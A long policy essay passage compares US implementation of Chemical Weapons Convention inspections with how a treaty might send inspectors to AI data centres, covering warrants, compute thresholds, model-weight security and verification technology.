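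The rule also removes some trade data. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters and importers do not have to report a mixture containing less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, although they may still need an export licence or a certificate from the buyer about its use. If a country with a 30 percent limit reports importing the Louisiana mixture, the OPCW may find no matching American export. Comparing import and export reports is one way to detect diverted shipments, and harmless mismatches like this make suspicious ones harder to notice.

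Nobody seems to have published a count of the American plants that section 402 exempts. Lowering the limit to 30 percent would make more plants eligible for inspection without adding inspections, because the United States can receive at most 20 routine inspections a year for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined, however many plants it declares. But companies like the one in Louisiana could no longer be sure of avoiding routine inspections.

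### Three years without American plants

The United States submitted its declaration of industrial plants in early May 2000, three years after the deadline. Tucker, writing in 2001, blamed the delay on the difficulty of passing the Implementation Act and a quarrel within the executive branch over which agency would lead. Until the declaration arrived, the OPCW could not make routine visits to American chemical companies.

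By mid-June 1999, OPCW inspectors had carried out 120 inspections at commercial plants. Most of the burden fell on the European Union, because the United States had not yet declared its industry and American competitors were not being inspected. Smithson reported that Italy, France, Germany and China had threatened in the Executive Council to stop inspections on their territory until the Americans made their declarations. Tucker says that the European states "finally rebelled" in 1999 and refused further inspections. He does not say how many inspections were lost, but the refusal cannot have lasted long, because the OPCW inspected 140 industrial sites in 2000.

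Tucker writes that Iran and other countries that were late with their own declarations were happy to use the American delay as an excuse, and that the United States could hardly complain.

This delay happened because the treaty needed a national statute and Congress attached that statute to unrelated business, such as the Iran sanctions that led Clinton to veto the first bill. None of the statute's individual protections caused it. A treaty that depends on national laws can therefore lose years of inspections even if those laws end up giving inspectors broad access.

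### How far could inspectors walk?

Once inspectors reached American plants, they argued with their hosts about how much they could see. A chemical site often contains several plants, only some of which make anything that must be declared. According to Tucker, American officials defined the perimeter of a site narrowly and restricted inspectors so much that the inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals. The officials accepted that verifying this was a proper aim, but insisted that inspectors identify a specific "ambiguity" before seeing the whole facility or entering an undeclared plant on the same site.

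The American position had some support in the Convention, which makes the declared plant the focus of a Schedule 2 inspection and ties access to the rest of the site to the host's duty to clear up ambiguities. But inspectors who see only the declared plant will rarely find an ambiguity elsewhere on the site. The American position also makes the concentration rule more harmful. If the Louisiana company's reactor stood beside a declared plant, inspectors could walk past the building every few years without a right to look inside.

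Tucker adds that the companies were generally willing to compromise, but government officials, notably in the Commerce Department, refused. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same sites several times, so the companies had to put up with more visits because of officials who were supposedly protecting their secrets.

There is no public account of how this dispute ended. The two sides were still deadlocked when Tucker described it in 2001. Smithson wrote in early 2004, in the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention*, that the OPCW had completed 524 inspections at industrial sites, apparently without significant hitches. In 2007, Tucker wrote that verification had "operated fairly well", and the four main gaps he identified did not include access to American plants. The two sides may have compromised, or the OPCW may have given up, in which case inspectors would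 still be seeing less of each site than the negotiators intended.

### How many plants do inspectors see?

The OPCW inspects far fewer plants than it could. The OPCW (2025) gives the following figures for 2024 in its report on that year:

| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector days | Average days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
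| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 2,223 | 11 |

An inspector day is one inspector working for one day, so a team of four uses four a day. Only ten of the 200 visits worldwide went to Schedule 3 plants. This is another reason to think the 80 percent rule has prevented few inspections, because an American company that avoids declaring a Schedule 3 mixture escapes only a small chance of a visit.

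Plants that make unscheduled chemicals received two-thirds of the visits, but 77 countries had declared 5,225 such plants by November 2006. If the number were the same today, 137 visits a year would reach each plant about once every 38 years. Inspections are rare for most owners, although the true odds depend on how many plants are large enough to be inspected and how risky the OPCW considers each one.

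The United States had hosted 100 industry inspections by about January 2009, almost nine years after it declared its plants. China, with its much larger chemical industry, hosted its 500th in 2024, according to UNODA.

No routine inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme at a commercial plant. When the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection, it announced that the four sites inspected that day had complied with the Convention, as Diplomat Magazine reported. Inspection reports are confidential, so lesser problems may never become public. The clean record is consistent both with widespread compliance and with cheats avoiding declared plants. In 2003 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board warned that inspections, except perhaps challenge inspections, could not then detect the misuse of unscheduled chemicals. Finding few violations is therefore poor evidence that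 the American limits did no harm.

### Four kinds of loss

A national law can weaken verification by keeping inspectors out of places they would otherwise see. The three years without American inspections are the clearest case. Tucker's account of restricted access at American plants is specific, but it is one expert's summary and does not name the sites. The text of section 402 shows that some mixtures are exempt, but not that anything is hidden in them. Everything else about lost access is conjecture. No president is known to have refused an inspection, and no judge is known to have denied a warrant.

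The second kind of loss is evidence that inspectors cannot collect or use. The American ban on sending samples abroad could cause such losses, but there is no public record of it keeping an industrial sample from a foreign laboratory. Losses at American military sites are better documented, though no statute caused them. Army officials, citing safety, refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, although companies routinely weigh containers of the same type. According to Smithson, officials admitted privately that some containers were not full and that weighing them would have exposed errors in the American declaration.

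She also describes escorts who would not lend inspectors an electrical adapter, or let them buy one in a shop, because it was not on the list of approved equipment. Inspectors graded each host's cooperation as excellent, very good or good, and the United States consistently received the lowest grade, good. Her sources for this were anonymous, and she says relations later improved, but these episodes suggest that an uncooperative escort can limit an inspection as much as a restrictive law can.

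The third kind is imitation, and warnings about it were frequent. Smithson told the Senate that Russian and Chinese officials had privately said their countries would not hesitate to cite the American exemptions to keep inspectors away (Smithson (2002), in *Prepared Statement Before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs*). Two years later she wrote that Russia, China, India and even American allies had threatened to copy the exemptions. India did adopt a sample ban and a right of refusal. The other threats are evidence of irritation and bargaining, since governments often make threats they don't carry out.

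The 80 percent rule is a useful test of these predictions, because Smithson expected other countries to consider copying it too. Instead, the member states agreed on 30 percent only 19 months after Congress passed its figure. One country's high threshold gave the others an incentive to bind everyone to a lower one, and a common limit also made trade figures easier to compare. Governments seem less likely to copy each other's rules when they can quickly agree on a shared standard.

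The United States also lost standing to criticise others, which is the fourth kind of loss. Iran answered American accusations in 2003 by pointing to America's own record, and several governments used the missing American declaration as an excuse. Both are documented, but it is conjecture that the United States would otherwise have pressed its accusations further. Tucker found it unclear why the United States never requested a challenge inspection in Iran.

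Later events suggest that the damage to American standing was limited. Caves and Carus (2022), in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order*, describe a series of votes in which the United States and its allies defeated Russia, China and Iran at the OPCW. In 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to create a team that would identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's rights under the Convention, and only 12 states joined Russia, China and Iran in opposing this, down from 21 in 2018. By then the American exemptions had been law for more than 20 years. The United States may have lost some arguments because of them, but it still assembled large majorities.

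### Other causes of weak inspections

Many of the limits on OPCW inspectors would have arisen without the Implementation Act. Lack of money is the clearest example. In 2001 about two-thirds of the member states had not paid their regular dues, and Director-General Bustani warned that he might have to cut industry inspections from 140 a year to 25. The United States also owed nearly $1.7 million for inspections on its own territory. Inspections did not fall as far as Bustani had warned. Smithson's totals for the start of 2002 and for February 2004 imply about a hundred a year, which is still fewer than in 2000.

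More money or staff would not necessarily have given inspectors more time at industrial plants. In 2005, the OPCW spent 15,519 inspector days watching countries destroy their chemical weapons and 2,651 on industry. Tucker wanted it to monitor more of the destruction with cameras and flow meters, so that inspectors could spend more time at plants that make unscheduled chemicals. The last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023, yet the OPCW spent only 2,223 inspector days on industry in 2024, about a sixth less than in 2005. Section 402 cannot explain this worldwide fall. Resistance from governments may be part of the reason. Pakistan argued in 2003 that the OPCW should not inspect more makers of "relatively harmless" chemicals at the expense of inspecting makers of listed ones, and other developing countries objected that they would bear more of the burden.

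Inspectors also lost powers through rules the members adopted together. One rule lets hosts copy inspectors' notebooks and the contents of their computers and cameras. Another lets the host government keep any recording device it says still holds data unrelated to the inspection. Smithson argued that inspectors would now hesitate to write down a suspicion, since a government that disliked their notes could bar them from its territory.

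A third rule lets the host insist on software that shows inspectors a chemical only if it matches one on the Convention's schedules, so a country that invents an unlisted agent has a good chance of passing the test. The Convention does not mention this right, which its members approved at their first conference in May 1997.

These rules probably affect far more inspections than the American sample ban does, because they apply in every member state and on ordinary visits. American law is not to blame for them, since the first conference took place 17 months before the Implementation Act passed, and other governments pushed for copying the notebooks. But Tucker notes that the United States did nothing effective to stop the rules.

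Some countries still declare late, more than two decades after the American delay ended in 2000. The OPCW (2025) found that 88 countries had plants or activities to declare for 2023 and that 68 of them, or 77 percent, did so on time. The American delay is very unlikely to explain why the other 20 did not.

Syria and Russia committed the most serious violations, which had nothing to do with American factories. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the Convention in 2013, and Russia protected it. Russia also refused to let the OPCW investigate the scene of Alexei Navalny's poisoning. Caves and Carus connect the breakdown of consensus at the OPCW with these events and with a wider struggle over American power. Governments prepared to use nerve agents did not need an American statute as a precedent for obstructing inspectors, though some may have found it convenient to cite.

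Members' reluctance to accuse each other also belongs on this list, because the OPCW can carry out a challenge inspection only if a member requests one. American law made such requests less attractive by giving the target an excuse to refuse. But more than 190 other members could have requested an inspection, and most had no similar exemption that would have made doing so embarrassing.

### What did the protections buy?

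Defenders of the protections can cite two gains to weigh against these losses. One is American membership, which brought the OPCW its largest contributor and gave inspectors access to American plants and to one of the world's two largest stockpiles of chemical weapons. Congress had ordered the Army in 1985 to destroy the old stockpile, so most of the weapons would have been destroyed anyway. But without membership, no international inspector would have had the right to confirm it. If a few rarely used restrictions were needed to secure American membership, verification gained much more than it lost.

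This argument works best for the warrants, which the Senate demanded before it approved the treaty, but it does not work for section 402, which Congress enacted after the United States had joined.

The other supposed gain is industry's cooperation. Companies that trust an inspection are more likely to brief inspectors fully and show them useful records. By early 2002 the OPCW had carried out more than 300 inspections of commercial plants, and according to Smithson there had been no complaints that it had compromised business secrets. But she was describing plants "in the United States or elsewhere", and most of them were in countries without an American-style sample ban or a right of refusal. Companies there seem to have been satisfied with the treaty's own safeguards.

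American companies had told the Senate much the same, and their representatives had been willing to accept the 30 percent limit. The compensation scheme and the ban on releasing company files are more likely to have secured the industry's cooperation, because it had asked for that kind of protection. Both measures leave inspectors' powers almost unchanged.

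## If a treaty sent inspectors to AI firms, who could refuse them entry?

No treaty sends inspectors to AI firms. If the United States joined one and reused its 1998 law on chemical inspections, a firm could refuse inspectors entry until a judge issued a warrant, and the judge would have to deny the warrant if there was too little evidence. Congress could exempt smaller sites by setting a high threshold for declarations, and the President could block the inspection of any site on national security grounds. That presidential power would probably harm an AI treaty more than it has harmed the Chemical Weapons Convention, because American intelligence agencies already take a close interest in what the leading AI laboratories discover.

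### The inspections that researchers have proposed

Developers train AI models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Most proposals begin with these chips because inspectors can count them, while software is easy to copy and hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as feasible today, although inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

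Establishing what the chips are computing is much harder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group led from Oxford University, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about this, but might be able to after a few years of serious effort. Governments would need to install special verification devices in data centres and build a computing facility that both sides had checked, where each could test the other's claims without seeing its secrets.

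The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use a total of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

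The MIRI draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government would have to grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours, and no country would receive more than 20 such inspections a year. But an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Convention gives an accused state no such veto. Another version of the MIRI treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, is closer to the Convention. A council of 15 would approve challenge inspections by majority vote, so no single country would have a veto.

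A third proposal came from a two-day research event in April 2026, where about 60 people worked with Uppsala University's records of past arms control treaties. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. It would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to the most important data centres. An unusual reading could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. This would address a problem at the OPCW, where members have the right to request challenge inspections but don't use it.

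The Uppsala proposal does not mention national law, and Harack and colleagues devote no chapter to it. The draft by Scher and colleagues does address it, requiring each country to set up an agency and pass penalties for forbidden research. They cite the Implementation Act as a precedent for binding private firms to a treaty, but that act also lets American firms and the President keep inspectors out. Their article on challenge inspections requires only that the host nation grant access and does not specify what happens if the owner of the site refuses.

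### Could Congress pass such a law?

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, but a treaty may extend them. In 1913, Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal courts held that it had no authority to do so. The government then made a treaty to protect the birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri objected that game was a matter for the states, but in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the laws necessary to implement it.

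The Court could have reconsidered that rule in *Bond v. United States* (2014), which arose under the Implementation Act itself. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon under the act, which copies the Convention's broad definition of the term. All nine justices sided with Bond. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress must speak clearly before a court will apply such a law to a local crime that states normally punish. He did not reconsider *Holland*. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that a treaty does not expand Congress's power to legislate at home.

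These cases would probably not prevent Congress from opening data centres to inspectors. Companies that sell computing across the country take part in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty, so such a law should survive even if the Court overruled *Holland*. *Bond* is mainly a warning against copying a treaty's definitions into criminal law. Under the MIRI draft, for example, governments would have to assume that anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. An American court would be unlikely to convict on that assumption, since prosecutors normally have to prove intent. Congress also could not use *Holland* to avoid the Fourth Amendment, because a treaty cannot override the Bill of Rights.

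In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how American courts might treat two other policies: requiring government approval before a firm trains or releases a model, and classifying AI research as secret. They concluded that either would need new legislation, because the Supreme Court's "major questions doctrine" stops agencies from claiming sweeping powers under old statutes. By the same reasoning, a president probably could not use existing export controls to send foreign inspectors into data centres.

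Mark and Scher expected an approval scheme to survive in court if Congress drafted it carefully. They were less confident about classifying research, because the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Their study has no chapter on searches, but its argument about speech could affect warrants. A criminal warrant requires a valid crime, so if a court struck down the MIRI draft's ban on certain AI research, inspectors could not get one to look for evidence of that research, though they could still get one to look for undeclared chips.

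### A warrant for a data centre

Suppose a cloud company has a data centre in Iowa with 20,000 H100s and rents most of them to an AI developer. If the company refused a routine inspection, a law modelled on section 305 of the Implementation Act would let the government ask a judge for an administrative warrant. None of these proposals includes an affidavit for this purpose. One adapted from the chemical version might have to show the following:

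- The treaty is in force for the United States.
- The company's latest declaration puts the site's capacity at 20,000 H100s, which is above the threshold for inspection.
- The treaty organisation selected the site by a published rule, such as a random draw in which larger declared capacity means a higher chance of a visit.
- The purpose of the visit is to check that the declared chips are present and that the site's records account for their use.
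- The inspectors will enter named halls and examine serial numbers, power and network readings, and logs of how long each job ran and on which chips.
- The affidavit names every tenant whose equipment or records the inspectors will examine.
- The site has not already had the maximum number of inspections for the year.
- The affidavit gives the earliest start and the latest finish.

Declared capacity is a good basis for choosing which companies to inspect because each company reports the figure itself. A judge can compare it with the threshold without deciding whether the company's models are dangerous, a question on which experts disagree. Selecting by capacity also makes it harder for officials to harass a laboratory that has criticised the government, which is the kind of abuse administrative warrants are meant to prevent. If the law allowed inspections of "laboratories whose models raise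 concern", officials could choose almost any target.

A dye maker usually owns its building, reactor and records, but in a data centre one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third the model that runs on them. American courts do not let a hotel clerk consent to a search of a guest's room, and they might similarly hold that a cloud company cannot consent to an inspection on behalf of an AI developer. Each could then refuse separately, and the government might need a warrant that covered both.

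A warrant authorises a visit that ends, so it is poorly suited to continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for a permanent presence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector on site. Congress could license large data centres similarly and argue that they belong to a closely regulated industry, which inspectors may enter without a warrant, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to recognise new industries of that kind. Congress would also have to leave out the 1998 rule that nobody can be required to waive a constitutional right in return for a federal benefit, since a licence might count as such a benefit.

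### Probable cause to suspect a training run

A law that copied section 305 would require probable cause to believe that someone had broken the law, or was breaking it, before a challenge inspection could go ahead without consent. Mustard agent found anywhere outside a few permitted uses is evidence of a violation, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips and electricity as lawful work and may differ from a permitted run only in its size. A satellite can detect the heat from a data centre, and the local utility knows how much power it draws. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that outsiders could reliably identify a training run from power consumption if a government was trying to disguise it.

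A judge would also have little time. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s working at half their maximum speed need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a secret site with 10,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and nobody would have exceeded it before then. By the time inspectors arrived, the developer could have moved the finished model elsewhere and deleted the logs. Unlike a drain, which can hold traces of nerve agent for a long time, an AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

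The MIRI draft allows 24 hours for access, while the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the American government about five days after it learns of the site. A judge can rule within a day, but officials are unlikely to prepare a case that quickly unless the accuser gives them the evidence.

Congress could make the evidence easier to find by punishing earlier and more visible acts. If the law required firms to report every run above 10^22 operations in advance, as the MIRI draft does, the secret site's owner would break it within 17 minutes. If it required firms to declare their chips, the owner would be breaking it before the run began. Purchase records, shipping documents and an unexplained electricity contract might then give probable cause to search a building for undeclared chips, even if nobody knew what the chips were computing. Officials would still have to name the building, and *Verifying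 International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspections would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

The chips at a declared data centre are lawful, so the accusation has to be about their use. The best evidence would probably come from an employee. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking, and offer them asylum. An engineer who had started the forbidden run could give the first-hand account that American judges look for from an informant. Intercepted messages would raise the same problem of secret sources as in a chemical case.

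The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would rarely be enough for a criminal warrant. Suppose the new organisation monitors 2,000 data centres and one is carrying out a forbidden run. If its system detects 90 percent of such runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant sites, it will flag about 20 compliant sites and probably the one violating the ban. Each flagged site would then have only about a 4 percent chance of being the violator.

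An administrative warrant might still be possible. The main obstacle in a chemical case is that a foreign government picks the target. A rule that sends inspectors to every site with certain readings doesn't single anyone out, so it resembles the neutral plans that courts have accepted for safety inspections. The Uppsala paper defends automatic triggers on political grounds, but in the United States the legal advantage could be just as important. No court has considered the idea, and judges might reject it if the inspection could lead to prison sentences.

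### How a threshold could exempt the wrong sites

Congress can also keep inspectors away by not requiring a site to declare itself. The Implementation Act does this for chemical mixtures below its 80 percent limit, and an AI law could do the same for small numbers of chips. Suppose a treaty covers every cluster above 16 H100s, but Congress requires declarations only from sites with more than 1,000, to spare universities and small firms. The times below use Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

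| H100s | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Treaty requires a declaration | National law requires a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | No | No |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Yes | No |
| 900 | 3 hours | 13 days | Yes | No |
| 9,000, split equally among ten linked sites | 19 minutes | 31 hours | Yes | No, if it counts each site separately |

The MIRI researchers chose 16 chips partly because a cluster that small would need two years to reach the banned level. A site with 900 H100s could reach it in less than two weeks, and American law would not require its owner to tell anyone it existed.

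Splitting a run among several sites makes the gap larger. The last row assumes that the ten sites lose no speed over long-distance connections. If they lost half their speed, they would still finish in under three days. Harack and colleagues made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training runs with little loss, and concluded that rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart expected that a government trying to evade a treaty might link sites of about 5,000 chips each.

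Under the MIRI draft, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are, and governments may not disperse chips to avoid the limit. A national law that copied only the numerical limit would lose this safeguard. Even with the safeguard, officials would have to discover that the ten sites were connected, which is difficult if none of them has to be declared. The exemption would also make warrants harder to get, because an owner who has no duty to declare 900 chips commits no offence by keeping quiet about them. The government would therefore need evidence of the training run itself.

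A fixed threshold would also become more permissive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 900 chips could do work that would have taken about 24,000 at the start. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately tighten a threshold for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, but a threshold in an American statute would stay the same until Congress changed it.

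Congress could instead tell firms to follow whatever threshold the treaty organisation currently sets, but courts might not enforce that requirement. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, did not automatically become American law. Letting an American agency adopt each new threshold by regulation would be safer, but Mark and Scher warn that the regulatory process may be too slow for AI.

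There are good reasons not to send inspectors to every small cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends visiting only the largest ones and checking randomly chosen chips or racks, partly to protect trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations from some Schedule 3 plants that are too small for routine inspection. An AI law could likewise set a lower threshold for declaration than for inspection, so that small firms avoid routine visits but the treaty organisation still knows about their chips.

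### When the laboratory's work is a state secret

A dispute in December 2026 suggests that the President could use a power like section 307 far more easily against inspections of AI laboratories than against inspections of chemical plants. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

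The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, said the agency was considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography. The NSA also wanted to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. Its sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, found it unclear whether all of them had. VandeHei also reported that the NSA was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the research.

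None of this concerned treaty inspectors, but a government considering security clearances for the laboratories' own researchers is unlikely to welcome the Chinese inspectors whom the MIRI draft would station at American training sites. Under Section 307, a president can refuse an inspection that "may" threaten national security, and could now plausibly say that about inspecting any laboratory whose models can find weaknesses in widely used codes. The laboratory might not object to the refusal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

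Managed access would help less at an AI laboratory than at a chemical plant, where inspectors can test a drain without seeing the firm's secrets. The AI model whose training inspectors want to check may also be the one that finds weaknesses in codes. A refusal would also do more damage to an AI treaty, because only a few companies train the most capable models. The OPCW can lose access to one chemical plant and still inspect thousands of others, but a president could defeat much of an AI treaty's purpose by closing a handful of sites.

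Still, the secrets in the December dispute would not justify keeping inspectors out of a data centre altogether, because they were mathematical findings that nobody could learn by reading serial numbers or a power meter. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though they admit that other countries might find such differences unfair. This arrangement would work well for counting chips, but less well for checking what the chips had computed until someone builds the kind of privacy-preserving system that Harack and colleagues describe.

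The secrets may not last long either. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. Another Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a president might need to delay a visit to a laboratory for only a few months, until the findings were public or other countries had made them too. Section 307 sets no time limit. But even a short delay could defeat a challenge inspection, because a site with 10,000 H100s needs little more than a day to complete a forbidden run.

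## What could inspectors take away from an AI firm, and which secrets would the law guard?

An inspector could leave an AI firm with anything from a list of serial numbers to a complete copy of its best model. Losing the model would be far worse than losing any chemical sample, so firms and governments would almost certainly demand a law against taking a copy off the premises. Such a law need not prevent an AI treaty from working, because other governments mostly want short answers, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit. But they would need grounds to trust answers they had not worked out themselves, and current technology provides only some of those grounds.

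### What a rival would learn

If inspectors visited the data centre in Iowa, where an AI developer rents most of the 20,000 H100s, they might ask for any of the items below. The last column is inferred, since inspectors have not yet received such records under any treaty.

| Item | What it tells the inspectors | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Whether all the declared chips are there | The developer's capacity, and roughly when it could finish its next model |
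| Power readings | Whether the chips were busy | Little beyond the timing of large training runs |
| Training logs | How long each job ran and on how many chips | The size of each model, and which experiments failed |
| Code | What a job actually did | Methods that took years to develop and work on anyone's chips |
| Model weights | Which model the firm trained and what it can do | The finished product |
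| Test results | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | The model's weak points, including ways around its safeguards |

Training logs may be among the most valuable secrets an inspector could take from an AI firm. A large experiment ties up expensive chips for days or weeks, and a competitor who learned from the logs which experiments had failed would not have to repeat them.

Some of the secrets belong to other companies, because AI developers often license proprietary information from outside firms under non-disclosure agreements (Martinez, 2025). Unless those agreements or the new law made an exception, a supplier could sue the developer for showing inspectors what the treaty required.

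Inspectors can also take away ideas without copying any files. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations and have inspectors interview researchers. Their reports would keep as much sensitive information confidential "as possible". A note to the article cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to build a leading model. An auditor expert enough to follow such people's work could remember its main ideas.

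### Why the weights are worth more than a sample

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it answers a question. A chemist who analyses a teaspoonful from the New Jersey ink maker's reactor may learn part of the recipe, but still has to work out the rest, build a plant and make the ingredient. Someone who copies a model's weights, however, has the model itself, which performs exactly as well as the original and can be copied again for almost nothing. The developer still has its own copy, so no missing item would reveal the theft.

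A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive smaller than a phone, and a 10-gigabit connection could transmit it in under half an hour. A thief would need about 25 H100 chips to hold the weights in memory and run the model, compared with the thousands of chips needed to train it. Those 25 chips cost roughly $800,000 at 2025 prices.

A stolen model loses value quickly. The weights do not reveal how the developer produced them, and a better model usually follows within months. If Chinese developers are only 90 days behind American ones, as estimates reported by Reuters suggest, a Chinese company might gain only three months by stealing an American model.

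A leak of model weights can do more than commercial harm. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training cheaply. The developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. If the model can break into computer networks, a leak could hurt people with no connection to the developer, whereas a leaked method for making an ink ingredient hurts one company.

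### What would a ban on exporting samples mean?

The American ban on sending chemical samples to foreign laboratories is based on the assumption that a sample is in one place at a time. Location matters less for data. An analyst in Vienna could log in to a computer in Iowa and test a model without its weights leaving the room. An American developer may also keep copies of the model in data centres abroad to serve customers there, and a ban on taking samples out of the United States would not protect those copies.

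Congress would therefore have to define what inspectors may not take out of the country. Inspectors would lose very little if it banned only the export of weights and code. A ban on exporting "any data collected during an inspection", which a cautious lawyer might well propose, would stop the treaty organisation from receiving even the number of chips. The narrower ban has a partial precedent in a rule the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models unless their developers had already published them. Four months later, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

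A ban on moving weights could even help the treaty. To check how a developer uses a model, inspectors need to know about every copy of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. The same security would help the developer prevent theft and help inspectors account for every copy.

### Testing on the firm's premises

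The simplest arrangement is for inspectors to do all their work at the site. Chemical inspectors who stay at the plant have only portable instruments, but an AI firm already owns the best equipment for testing its model, so inspectors would lose little ability to analyze it by staying there.

Inspectors would give up independence, because the developer in Iowa could show them a doctored log or have them test a weaker model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart say that one of the main difficulties is making sure inspectors test the right model. They propose a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data from the other. It could confirm that the weights under test are the ones the firm trained or sells access to.

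They warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. TEE.fail (2025), an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, suggests that attackers with far less money could also succeed. The researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys that let them fake the proof that a job had run on an Nvidia chip in protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a firm under inspection has.

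Inspectors could check how the firm has wired its chips instead of looking at its files. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text of a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to train a model together. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the firm's methods. The size of the group matters because, at the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume for their MIRI treaty, 128 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations on their own in about three months.

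### Approved laboratories at home

A law could instead require the developer to send its model to an approved government or private laboratory in the United States. This would suit an American regulator who did not trust the developer. It would reassure China much less, because China would doubt an American laboratory's all-clear just as Iran would doubt one from Edgewood. The transfer would also create a second copy of the weights that someone could steal.

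China would find it easier to trust the jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. It is meant to solve what they call the "transparency-security tradeoff", in which governments believe that the openness they need to prove compliance makes them less secure. Scher and Thiergart called a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

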